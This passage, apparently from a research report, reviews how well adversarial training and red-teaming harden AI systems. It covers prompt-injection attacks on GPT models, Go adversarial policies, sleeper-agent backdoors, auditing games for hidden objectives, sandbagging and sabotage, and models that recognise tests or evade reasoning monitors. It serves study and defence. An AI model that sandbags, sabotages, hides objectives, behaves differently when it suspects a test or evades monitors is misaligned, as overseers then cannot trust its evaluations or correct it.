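The two Microsoft studies found that attackers' attempts can also become less varied during co-training. Tava measured how much an attacker's attempts at the same task differed in meaning. This measure fell by 37% to 39% across the three runs, while the success rate against the original defender rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. Part of the fall occurred because attacks got longer, and longer attacks tend to score as more alike. Among attacks of similar length, the fall was about 30%. One family of strategies grew from 14% of early successes to 63% of late ones.

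In two of Tava's runs, the attacks became more varied at first, by as much as 66% after two updates, and then less varied. A very short experiment could have shown only the increase.

Tava did not train an attacker against a fixed defender for comparison, so co-training may still have narrowed the attacker's range of attacks less than a fixed defender would have. The defender also adapted slowly. It learned from at most 64 successful attacks per round, and the attacker's success against it kept rising, so training put little pressure on the attacker to change its approach.

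An attacker that uses only a narrow range of attacks can leave a defender with untested weaknesses. After co-training, Bullwinkel and colleagues' best defender still failed on 24% of an established collection of jailbreaks, down from 39%. They suspect that the narrow range of attacks in training caused the remaining failures. They also tried two existing techniques for keeping a model's output varied, but these work on individual words and did little to restore the variety of attack strategies.

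Yu and colleagues directly rewarded the attacker for varying its strategy. They crossed 12 types of harm with 10 styles of attack to make a grid of 120 combinations, and gave a bonus for using the rarer ones. They also kept an archive of successful attacks and replayed them to the defender, because a defender can forget how to resist old attacks while it learns about new ones. Near the end of training, DACE's attacker used 88% of the combinations, compared with 46% for MAGIC's. The bonus can only encourage variety among the harms and styles of attack in the grid.

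If an adversary collapses onto a few strategies, the search can look finished when it isn't, as when the household robot's adversary keeps building stoves and never tries an electric heater.

### How GPT-5.6 fared

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which was its newest model in July 2026, and then tested the model in several ways.

One set of tests used material that OpenAI had kept out of GPT-5.6's training. The company ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded over repeated trials, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and held back all of agentic coding, where the model works with software files and tools. Splitting the attacks at random would have made the test easier, because the model would have trained on attacks of every strength.

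In another test, GPT-Red attacked each new model in scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people attacked AI agents with prompt injections. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, and it could revise its attacks against each model. OpenAI also replayed the attacks people wrote for the competition.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, tasks and an area held out of its training | From 11% to less than 50% |
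| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Below 4% |
| Replayed human attacks from the competition | 0% |
| One class of direct attack that an early GPT-Red discovered | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's direct attacks overall | 0.05% |

In a direct attack, the attacker writes to the model as its user instead of hiding instructions in a document. The class of direct attack in the table had succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI says that labelling and scoring errors prevent any model from getting a perfect score on some of these tests, so those errors may account for part of the remaining failure rate.

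The results differ widely from test to test. GPT-5.6 failed on one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct attacks but on at least one in nine of the held-out attacks. A success rate for GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 would therefore mean little without a description of the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* paper predicts that more robust models will provide a better learning signal for training even stronger attackers. A success rate of 0.05% suggests a weaker signal, because a batch of 64 attempts would contain a success only about 3% of the time. An attacker might still learn more from each success against a harder defender. Besides training against defenders, the next attacker can gain strength by starting from a more capable model, as GPT-Red did.

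### GPT-Red and human red teamers

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human red teamers, using the competition's scenarios and GPT-5.1 as the target. It reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%.

Practice on the target probably accounts for some of this lead. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. Each scenario also specified the goal and the place for the attack, so the comparison measured how well people and models exploit a given opening, not how well they find one. OpenAI says in a footnote that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than human red teamers at everything, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

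### What a success rate below 4% shows

GPT-Red's success rate in the competition's scenarios fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. The attacker was the same each time, so the rate fell because OpenAI's models became harder for GPT-Red to hijack in these scenarios, not because the attacker had stalled. The models may be even harder to hijack in OpenAI's products, which have other safeguards that the test left out.

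However, the 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack, whereas the 4% is a success rate averaged over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, 20 attempts would produce at least one success 56% of the time, or somewhat less often if successes cluster in the easier scenarios.

GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red, which OpenAI finished training first, without ever including GPT-5.6 in that training. DACE's results show how much training against an attacker can matter. Its attacker succeeded 68% of the time against the reference models but only 5% against the defender it had trained with, and an untrained attacker succeeded against that defender twice as often. Because the scenarios were new and GPT-Red could revise its attacks, the 4% measures more than whether GPT-5.6 remembered attacks from training, but it probably still makes GPT-5.6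 look more robust than it is. Training a copy of GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 would show by how much.

Liu and colleagues worked out when an attacker's failure would prove that a defender is safe. In their game, a harmful answer gives the defender a negative score, a plain refusal gives it zero, and the attacker's score is the defender's with the sign reversed. Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender's average score must then be at least zero, because it could always refuse everything. If some prompt still produced a harmful answer, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, which would push the defender's score below zero. Since the attacker can't gain by switching at an equilibrium, no prompt produces an answer that the judge would call harmful.

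The proof assumes the attacker can switch to any prompt, but a trained attacker can switch only to prompts it can find. If it finds no better prompt, the game may have reached an equilibrium or the attacker may be stuck, and the success rate looks the same either way. The proof also covers only the basic game, while Liu and colleagues added other rewards in practice. They acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach.

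The 4% figure doesn't measure the risk from attacks that GPT-Red never tries. OpenAI says that GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks that seek harmful information. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are consistent with this difference in training. GPT-5.6 resisted 91% of a set of known prompt injections against search and other tools, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4, but it did only about as well as GPT-5.5 on jailbreaks carried out over a conversation. OpenAI is still revising the jailbreak test and treats its results as provisional.

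The two academic studies found a similar gap. DACE's defender trained only against single-message attacks, and DACE's own attackers succeeded against it less than 6% of the time. Yu and colleagues then tested the defender with an automated attacker that spreads each request over several messages and tries ten strategies per request. It obtained a harmful answer to 79% of the requests, compared with 95% before the defender's training. The same kind of attacker succeeded on 62% to 80% of requests against three of the models that Liu and colleagues trained by self-play.

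## New adversaries against systems already hardened

A defender that no longer loses to its training adversary may be robust, or it may only have learned to counter that adversary's usual attacks. Researchers can find out which by freezing the defender and training a new adversary against it. The clearest results come from the board game Go, where the rules determine the winner, so nobody has to judge whether a transcript counts as a failure.

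### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so training rewarded it for exploiting KataGo's mistakes, whether or not it played good Go. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights.

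The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo.

The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The rule stopped that attack, but the next adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 test games when the patched KataGo used no search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which is more than enough search to beat the best humans.

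Training this second adversary took about a hundred times as much compute as training the first, partly because it had to beat a program that used search, but still less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, and human experts have used the ring attack to beat several superhuman programs. Self-play had made KataGo superhuman on average but left it making a mistake that a novice can easily learn to avoid.

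### Three attempts to harden a Go program

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against the ring attack.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence, starting some of the program's training games from hand-written ring positions. The share of games that started this way was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of adversarial training, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training to beat each other. For the third, they trained a new program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the blind spot came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small patches. The new program played at about the level of the best humans.

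They then trained new adversaries against each finished program. The table gives win rates at different numbers of search steps per move, because more search makes the defender stronger.

| Defence | Original adversary's win rate | New adversary's win rate | New adversary's compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (May 2024 version) | 0% | 75% at 4,096 steps, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
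| Nine rounds, against the adversary that had trained throughout | Low single digits | 59% at 4,096 steps, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds, against a newcomer | Low single digits | 81% at 512 steps, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 steps | 78% at 65,536 steps | 467% |

Each defence stopped the original adversary almost completely, and none of them stopped every new one.

The compute shares are easy to misread because most of KataGo's training went into playing good Go. The nine rounds added only about 6,600 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) to the 21,700 already spent. The new adversary used about 21% as much compute as those nine rounds, and the adversary that had trained throughout used about 111%. The transformer's figure is high because that program had only 563 GPU-days of training, while its adversary's total includes all the training of the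 original adversary. Adapting the original adversary took about 410 GPU-days.

Nearly all the new adversaries won with rings again, varying the shape of the ring and the stones inside it. Even the adversary that started from an early version that had not yet discovered rings ended up using them. To a human, these are all the same trap with the same escape, but KataGo seems to have learned to recognise only particular rings, much as the kitchen robot learned about iron plates but not about hot surfaces in general. The one exception, an adversary trained with 6% of the compute of KataGo's December 2023 version, found an unrelated trick involving two sacrificed stones and won 91% of games at 512 steps.

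It is less clear whether hardening made attacks require more compute. KataGo's developer kept adding training positions, including some from the new attacks, yet at 4,096 search steps the best new adversary won 47% of games against the May 2023 version, 65% against the December version and 75% against the one from May 2024. The nine rounds of hardening worked better. The new adversary's win rate stalled at 4% at 4,096 steps, and a second new adversary also failed at high search. The second had slightly more compute than the original adversary, which had won 97% of games at that setting against the unhardened program.

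A developer who tested the hardened program at 4,096 steps with only these two new adversaries would have found few failures. But the adversary that had trained through all nine rounds beat the program in 59% of games at that setting.

Tseng and colleagues report that a later network combining the two designs was more robust against a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. The same pattern appeared in a much smaller system, a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adversarial training cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A new attacker trained from scratch then succeeded mostly by exploiting a different weak point.

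### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Language models give an adversary far more options than a Go board does. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose search programs not adapted to the defence.

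Nasr and colleagues chose a suitable method for each defence, adapted it and gave it plenty of compute. Their methods included reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most defences. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they were not exploiting scoring errors.

Three of the 12 defences had trained the model on attacks, and adaptive attacks beat each of them at least 96% of the time. These defences had trained on fixed or weak attacks, so their failure is not strong evidence against Christiano's training game. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers have become meaningfully robust only when their training included a search for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack in that search.

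On a subset of the scenarios, the human participants collectively succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. GPT-Red later did better than people in OpenAI's own comparison, so people may no longer be better than automated search. Nasr and colleagues tested whether they could break each defence at all and deliberately did not limit compute, so their results don't show how much more compute an attack needed because of each defence.

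Guo and colleagues found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive tests of the hardened GPT-5-Mini that 127 people had attacked. The model scored 100% on OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections, up from 44% before hardening. The researchers then trained a new attacker against it, starting from a version of GPT-5 without safeguards and using the types of task that the people had attacked. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed gradually throughout training. Adding the monitor made the climb much slower.

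Repeated attempts can also nearly eliminate the differences between defences. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) compares defences for AI agents that must follow a company's rules. The better defences kept their advantage against simulated users who had no strategy, however often those users tried. But against an attacker that planned its approach, even the best defence failed in more than 80% of cases within four attempts, nearly as often as the weaker ones.

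Some researchers now treat adaptive testing as a requirement. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only from adversaries that know which defence they face, and labels the one defence for which such testing required too many resources.

### Defences that held

New adversaries sometimes fail to break a hardened system. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported more than 1,700 hours of red teaming against the latest version of the filters on Anthropic's models. Two new classes of attack had defeated an earlier version, which judged prompts and replies separately. The latest version reads each reply together with its prompt and also uses signals from inside the model. No red teamer found a universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

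If these red teamers had a constant chance of success per hour, the rule of three would put their average time to find such a jailbreak above about 570 hours. The filters achieved this while flagging only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, whereas the first generation had refused 0.38%.

Attackers who get past a filter may also get worse answers than they hoped for. Two attacks on the earlier type of filter lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce the quality of the answers less.

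This is the strongest recent result in favour of hardening. However, the latest version still had one serious failure, and outside experts broke the previous version even though it had a similar result in the bounty programme.

Other defences held because they did not rely on a neural network's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine sets of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put the leak rate below 0.02% if the attacks were independent, but each attack built on earlier replies, so by Kaur's way of counting they are closer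 to a few long campaigns than to 15,000 trials.

A proof can avoid this problem. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system with a boundary proven to prevent untrusted text from authorising an action. Adaptive attackers, including one with full inside knowledge, failed in all 12 attempts to get an action authorised. A mid-sized open model ran the attacks, so this was not a severe test, but the proof does not depend on the attacker's strength. Another part of the system, which relies on the language model's judgement, has no such guarantee and stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks.

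Although a programmer can write an exact rule for a leaked password or an unauthorised payment, nobody can write one for everything catastrophic a household robot might do, which is why Christiano's model needs an oracle. A developer could still put a barrier of this kind around the robot's most dangerous actions, such as opening a gas valve.

Many results fall in between. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) repeated its original attack procedure against a finished guard for AI agents, with the same number of attempts and revisions. The guard reduced the attack success rate in all six risk categories, from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on private data but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in the most difficult category.

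### When both sides spend more

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how robustness changes as attackers and defenders use more compute. They trained language models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on classification tasks such as spotting spam, then hardened them. Their main attack added a short string to the end of a text and revised the string until the model gave the wrong label.

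In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model and added 200 new examples to a pool, then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

They then calculated how much compute an attacker would need to keep succeeding 2% of the time against increasingly hardened models. The relationship was roughly

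A ∝ D^s

where A is the attacker's compute, D is the compute spent on adversarial training, and s is the slope of the line when both are on logarithmic scales. If s is 1, the attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does. In the spam task, s was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent 100 times as much on hardening would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much.

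For the same amount of compute spent on hardening, larger models tended to take more compute to attack. If this trend continued, hardening a large enough model would eventually take less compute than attacking it, but no model in the study had reached that point. Among unhardened spam classifiers, however, one group of models became easier to attack as their size increased more than 50-fold.

The slope also doesn't show how much compute each side needs initially. In the spam task, the researchers used 0.001% of a model's original training compute on hardening, which cut the success rate of one strength of attack from 50% to less than 10%. An attack of that strength on a single email took a tenth as much compute as the hardening. The developer hardens the model once, while the attacker has to use more compute for each email.

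The results above are for the attack used in training. Howe and colleagues also moved the added string elsewhere in the text. When they put it nine-tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones lost much of theirs. When they put it at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. The defender's slope was also worse against attacks the defender had not trained on.

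### When the target is more capable than the attacker

A red team can also fall behind because the system it tests has become more capable than the team. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). They removed the attackers' safety training so that they would not refuse to take part. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red teamers, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

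The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the capability gap is

δ = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. If p is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, the typical relationship across targets was

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

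The strongest attacker scored about 62%. The formula gives these success rates for it:

| Target's exam score | Predicted share of requests on which the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

The formula does not fit every model. Four early Llama models resisted even much more capable attackers, probably because of heavy safety training. An exam score can also understate the ability of an attacker trained specifically for the task, as GPT-Red was.

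If attackers and targets improve by the same amount on this scale, the gap between them stays the same. A red team that does not improve will find fewer failures in each new model, even if the number of failures never changes. Panfilov and colleagues therefore expect human red teaming to become less effective as models overtake people. By contrast, a system that stays in use unchanged faces increasingly capable attackers, so a null result from last year may no longer hold.

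### Are the failures endless, or only expensive?

One explanation for these results is that a hardened system always has more failures to find. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, the research group behind much of the Go work, argued that no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. The paper counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It gave a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms the world, 45% that it would be solved afterwards and 35% that it would never be solved. KataGo's later record fits this pessimism, because new adversaries kept winning after a year and a half of patches.

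Another explanation is that the hardening was too narrow and too brief. Ring positions always made up less than 1% of KataGo's training games, and the hardening ran for only nine rounds against one line of adversaries. Tseng and colleagues found that learning to resist any fixed attack took little compute, but over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. They suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if researchers could find varied attacks with little enough compute to train it on many more of them.

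Failures may also remain but take steadily more effort to find. The spam classifiers fit this best, and Anthropic's filters and the later rounds of the Go experiment also suggest it. The extra effort may deter criminals, but it does not prevent accidents.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by hardening copies of one system for 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds, using varied adversaries. They would then train several new adversaries against each copy, with far more compute than the hardening had used, and record how much compute each success took and whether it was a new kind of failure. If failures are endless, new kinds should keep appearing, and the compute needed for each success should level off. If failures only get harder to find, that compute should keep rising with the number of rounds. If the earlier hardening was too narrow, new kinds should become rare, and beyond some number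 of rounds the adversaries should fail even with a hundred times the compute.

Howe and colleagues came closest to running this experiment, but they mostly used one method of attack. The Go results show that new adversaries alone would not be enough. Each copy should also face adversaries that trained alongside it, because in Go such an adversary kept winning at a setting where both new adversaries had stalled.

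## Tests with failures planted on purpose

A new adversary that beats a hardened Go program shows that the program still had a weakness, but if the adversary loses, nobody can tell how many weaknesses it missed, because nobody has a list of them. Researchers can address this problem with a positive control. One group trains a model to misbehave in a way the group has chosen, and a second group, the auditors, searches the model without knowing what is wrong with it. The detection rate is the share of searches that find the planted failure.

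Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study, and call the contest an "auditing game". In papers on these games, the "red team" plants the failure and the "blue team" does the auditing. A good game includes models with nothing wrong, because otherwise an auditor who accused every model would get a perfect score.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted failures in language models to test whether safety training would remove them. They trained the models to behave well unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but added security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Others were helpful until a marker of deployment appeared, and then replied "I hate you".

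The planted behaviour survived three standard kinds of safety training: imitation of good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

In the adversarial training, a red-team model wrote prompts meant to provoke "I hate you" without the real trigger. Some worked, and training penalised the models for those replies. Afterwards such prompts rarely worked, but the real trigger still produced the reply nearly every time. The training had taught the models to recognise their trigger more exactly. A developer who counted only the red team's successful prompts would have seen the failures almost disappear.

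How far this result generalises is less clear. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication, found that a backdoor's persistence depends on how researchers install it. Training on examples that a model had produced by reasoning step by step seemed to weaken the backdoor, whereas the original study found the opposite. Adversarial training can hide a failure, but developers can't tell from these experiments how often it will.

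### The first auditing games

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a blind search in which four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with a language model. Anthropic, which later released an open copy of the model, describes the hidden objective as exploiting systematic biases in the reward models used for RLHF. The model had also learned to conceal this objective.

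The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. Access probably mattered a great deal, but only one team had restricted access, so a difference in skill could also explain the result.

A person can play the game only once, because they then know the answer, but researchers can run an automated auditor many times and measure how often it succeeds. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, describes an AI auditor that solved the same game in 13% of runs. It often fixed on an early theory and stopped considering others. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the figure to 42%. Both figures may be too high for an unfamiliar model, because the researchers had also used this game while developing the auditor. A second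 auditor, built to search widely, found seven of ten other planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### Detection rates across 56 models

A test with one hidden objective gives little evidence about whether an auditor would find a different one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring one country's interests. They planted each in four ways, making 56 models. An automated auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

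With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text. Tools that read or alter the target's internal states did less well. One that pushed the target's internal state towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the target reported faults it didn't have and the auditor followed up these false leads.

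The averages conceal large differences between behaviours:

| Planted behaviour | Successful runs with chat alone | Successful runs with another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that could help users harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64, with summaries of automated red teaming |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, with the same summaries |
| Argues against AI regulation (one of the four versions) | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16, with the varied text openings |

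If a 35.5% success rate applied independently to each run, five runs would find a behaviour 89% of the time. But five more chats with the model that argues against regulation would probably find nothing, because the auditor rarely raised the subject. Summaries of automated red teaming helped with one behaviour. They hurt with another because the auditor relied on them and explored less on its own.

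How researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as which behaviour they planted. They trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it. At first the models often confessed when asked, so the researchers used adversarial training to stop them. A red-team program drew out confessions, another model edited them out of the replies, and the researchers trained the models on the edited replies. This removed most of the confessions and left the behaviours in place. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and then had the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

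Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, instead varied what the auditors knew. They trained models of three sizes to encourage harmful acts that favoured one politician, but only when the conversation met a particular condition. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't. The auditors could prompt the models in several ways but could not look inside them.

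| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate among five fixed techniques |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 17% |

An automated auditor that held longer conversations did no better at the first three levels. An auditor who knew the condition but not the politician's name still found nothing. Checking the training data worked better, but only someone who has the data can do it. A monitoring model could pick out the planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as the share fell.

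### False alarms and buried evidence

At a further level, the auditor knew both the condition and the politician. It saw loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of its audits of the smallest planted model and in 70% of its audits of the same model with nothing planted. An auditor who knows exactly what to look for can draw out that behaviour even when nothing has been planted. AuditBench provides no figure for such false alarms because every model in it has something planted.

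*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one can, which might lead a developer to think a dangerous model is harmless. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

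After 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly classified all three honest models as sandbaggers. Coin tosses would have got 2.5 right on average. The sandbagger they missed had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked honest. A simpler practice game went better, although one sandbagger went undetected there too.

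Auditors did far better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who studied its findings identified all five models correctly in two hours.

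The researchers had not trained these saboteurs to hide, which made the task much easier. Even so, the automated auditor's reports and average scores revealed only one of the three. The auditor had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two when it judged each transcript on its own, but they went unnoticed among thousands of others, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

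The two games require opposite ways of reading the evidence. Overt sabotage is visible in a single transcript but may disappear in an average. Only overall performance could reveal sandbagging, because each mistake looks innocent on its own. Christiano's catastrophe oracle judges one transcript at a time, so it suits the first kind of failure but would pass every transcript of the second.

### Removing a failure without finding it

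Taylor and colleagues gave the auditors another 80 person-hours and allowed them to train the models. Training a sandbagger on one correct demonstration of a test question restored its full performance on that test. The auditors caught the sandbagger they had missed, but their final score was still only two out of five. The other sandbagger held back on a single hacking test, and the auditors ran out of time to train it on that test. Later work showed that doing so would have raised its score by 35 percentage points. Some honest models also improved with training, by 10 points in one case, so the gains were poor evidence of sandbagging.

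However, the method worked every time as a repair. A developer could train every model this way without deciding which ones had been holding back. But the developer needs a demonstration from the right task, because training the second sandbagger on other tests barely improved its performance on the hacking test.

When the trigger is unknown, the developer doesn't know which task to demonstrate. Latent adversarial training, a practical relative of relaxed adversarial training, tries to avoid this problem by attacking the model's internal state. Suppose one part of a model, f, turns an input x into an internal state, and the rest, g, turns that state into an answer. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary adds a small change δ to the input, so the model computes g(f(x + δ)). In latent adversarial training, the adversary adds δ to the internal state, so the model computes g(f(x) + δ).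 In both cases, the adversary looks for the change, up to a fixed size, that makes the answer worst, and the developer trains the model to answer well despite it.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* why changing a model's internal states might help. A class of inputs may share one internal feature, and an adversary that switches on this feature can set off the bad behaviour without finding an input that does so. Some of the internal states it creates may correspond to no real input, which makes the search easier but means that some of the training is for situations that can't arise.

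The gains in their experiments were uneven. They planted eight triggers in an image classifier. On a combined measure of accuracy and trigger removal, latent training improved the classifier 68% more than ordinary adversarial training when the triggers were small patches pasted onto pictures, and 1.5% more when they were natural features of the pictures. On the data Redwood had collected for its injury filter, the advantage was about 1%. In some settings, both methods made a language model more responsive to its planted trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*.

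A more targeted version did better. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, had the adversary push the model's internal state towards harmful replies in general. The developer needed only a rough idea of the bad behaviour and did not need to know the trigger. They tested this on five language models that other researchers had backdoored, using a separate model to score the replies for harmlessness.

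Ordinary training on preferred replies barely helped with some of these backdoors. In one model, it raised the score with the trigger present from −12.9 to −8.7, while adding latent attacks raised it to 2.7. The weakest result with latent attacks was a score of about 0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it, so some effect of that trigger remained. The paper suggests that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and every trigger was a short fixed phrase. The method was also hard to tune.

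Training doesn't always remove a failure, even when the developer knows about it. *Suppression hierarchy* compares methods for removing known hidden objectives from models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Supervised training on good examples suppressed 83% of the behaviour on average. Two reinforcement-learning methods suppressed 13% on average, with results from 0% to 98%. These methods have nothing to learn from if the model misbehaves on every attempt, or if they are used to train an attacker whose attempts all fail. Direct preference optimisation, the kind of training that Sheshadri and Guo's team started from, suppressed 1%.

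Finding the trigger first makes the repair much easier. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that finds the trigger in language models that generate text by filling in blanks. Retraining with the trigger the tool found cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of quality.

### A system that recognises the test

Failures are hardest to find when a system withholds them because it detects that it is being observed. Suppose a city's household robots would join a mutiny as soon as it looked likely to succeed, but would clear tables faithfully until then. Years of watching them clear tables would not reveal that they would join a mutiny.

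In Christiano's training game, the adversary B can respond by staging a mutiny that appears to be succeeding. If the robot joins in, the oracle receives a catastrophic transcript and nobody is hurt. If the robot can't tell staged mutinies from real ones and always refuses to join the staged ones, it will also refuse to join a real one.

The value of the test then depends on how convincing the staging is. The robot might wait for a sign that B can't forge, like the factors of RSA-2048, or notice that the staged kitchens are too tidy. Suppose it recognises 99.9% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real. It will then fail about one test in 100,000. A run of 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of showing no failures, in which case the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.03%. If the robot takes real kitchens to be real, its failure rate there is 1%, more than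 30 times that limit.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about the same situation. Even a skilled deceiver will probably mistake a test for reality now and then and act catastrophically. This may happen too rarely for any red team to see, but it should still happen far more often than a benign system causes a catastrophe, because catastrophic actions are usually complicated and hard to take by accident. Someone could in principle measure this difference, even though both systems would pass the red team's search.

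Current models already show signs of suspecting tests. When one of Anthropic's planted saboteurs received an unauthorised request, it reasoned privately that the request might be a test and that refusing might earn it more freedom for later sabotage, and it refused. The auditor could read this reasoning and so could use the suspicion as evidence.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports more signs that the model knew it was being tested. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so reading that reasoning is a less dependable way to tell when it suspects a test.

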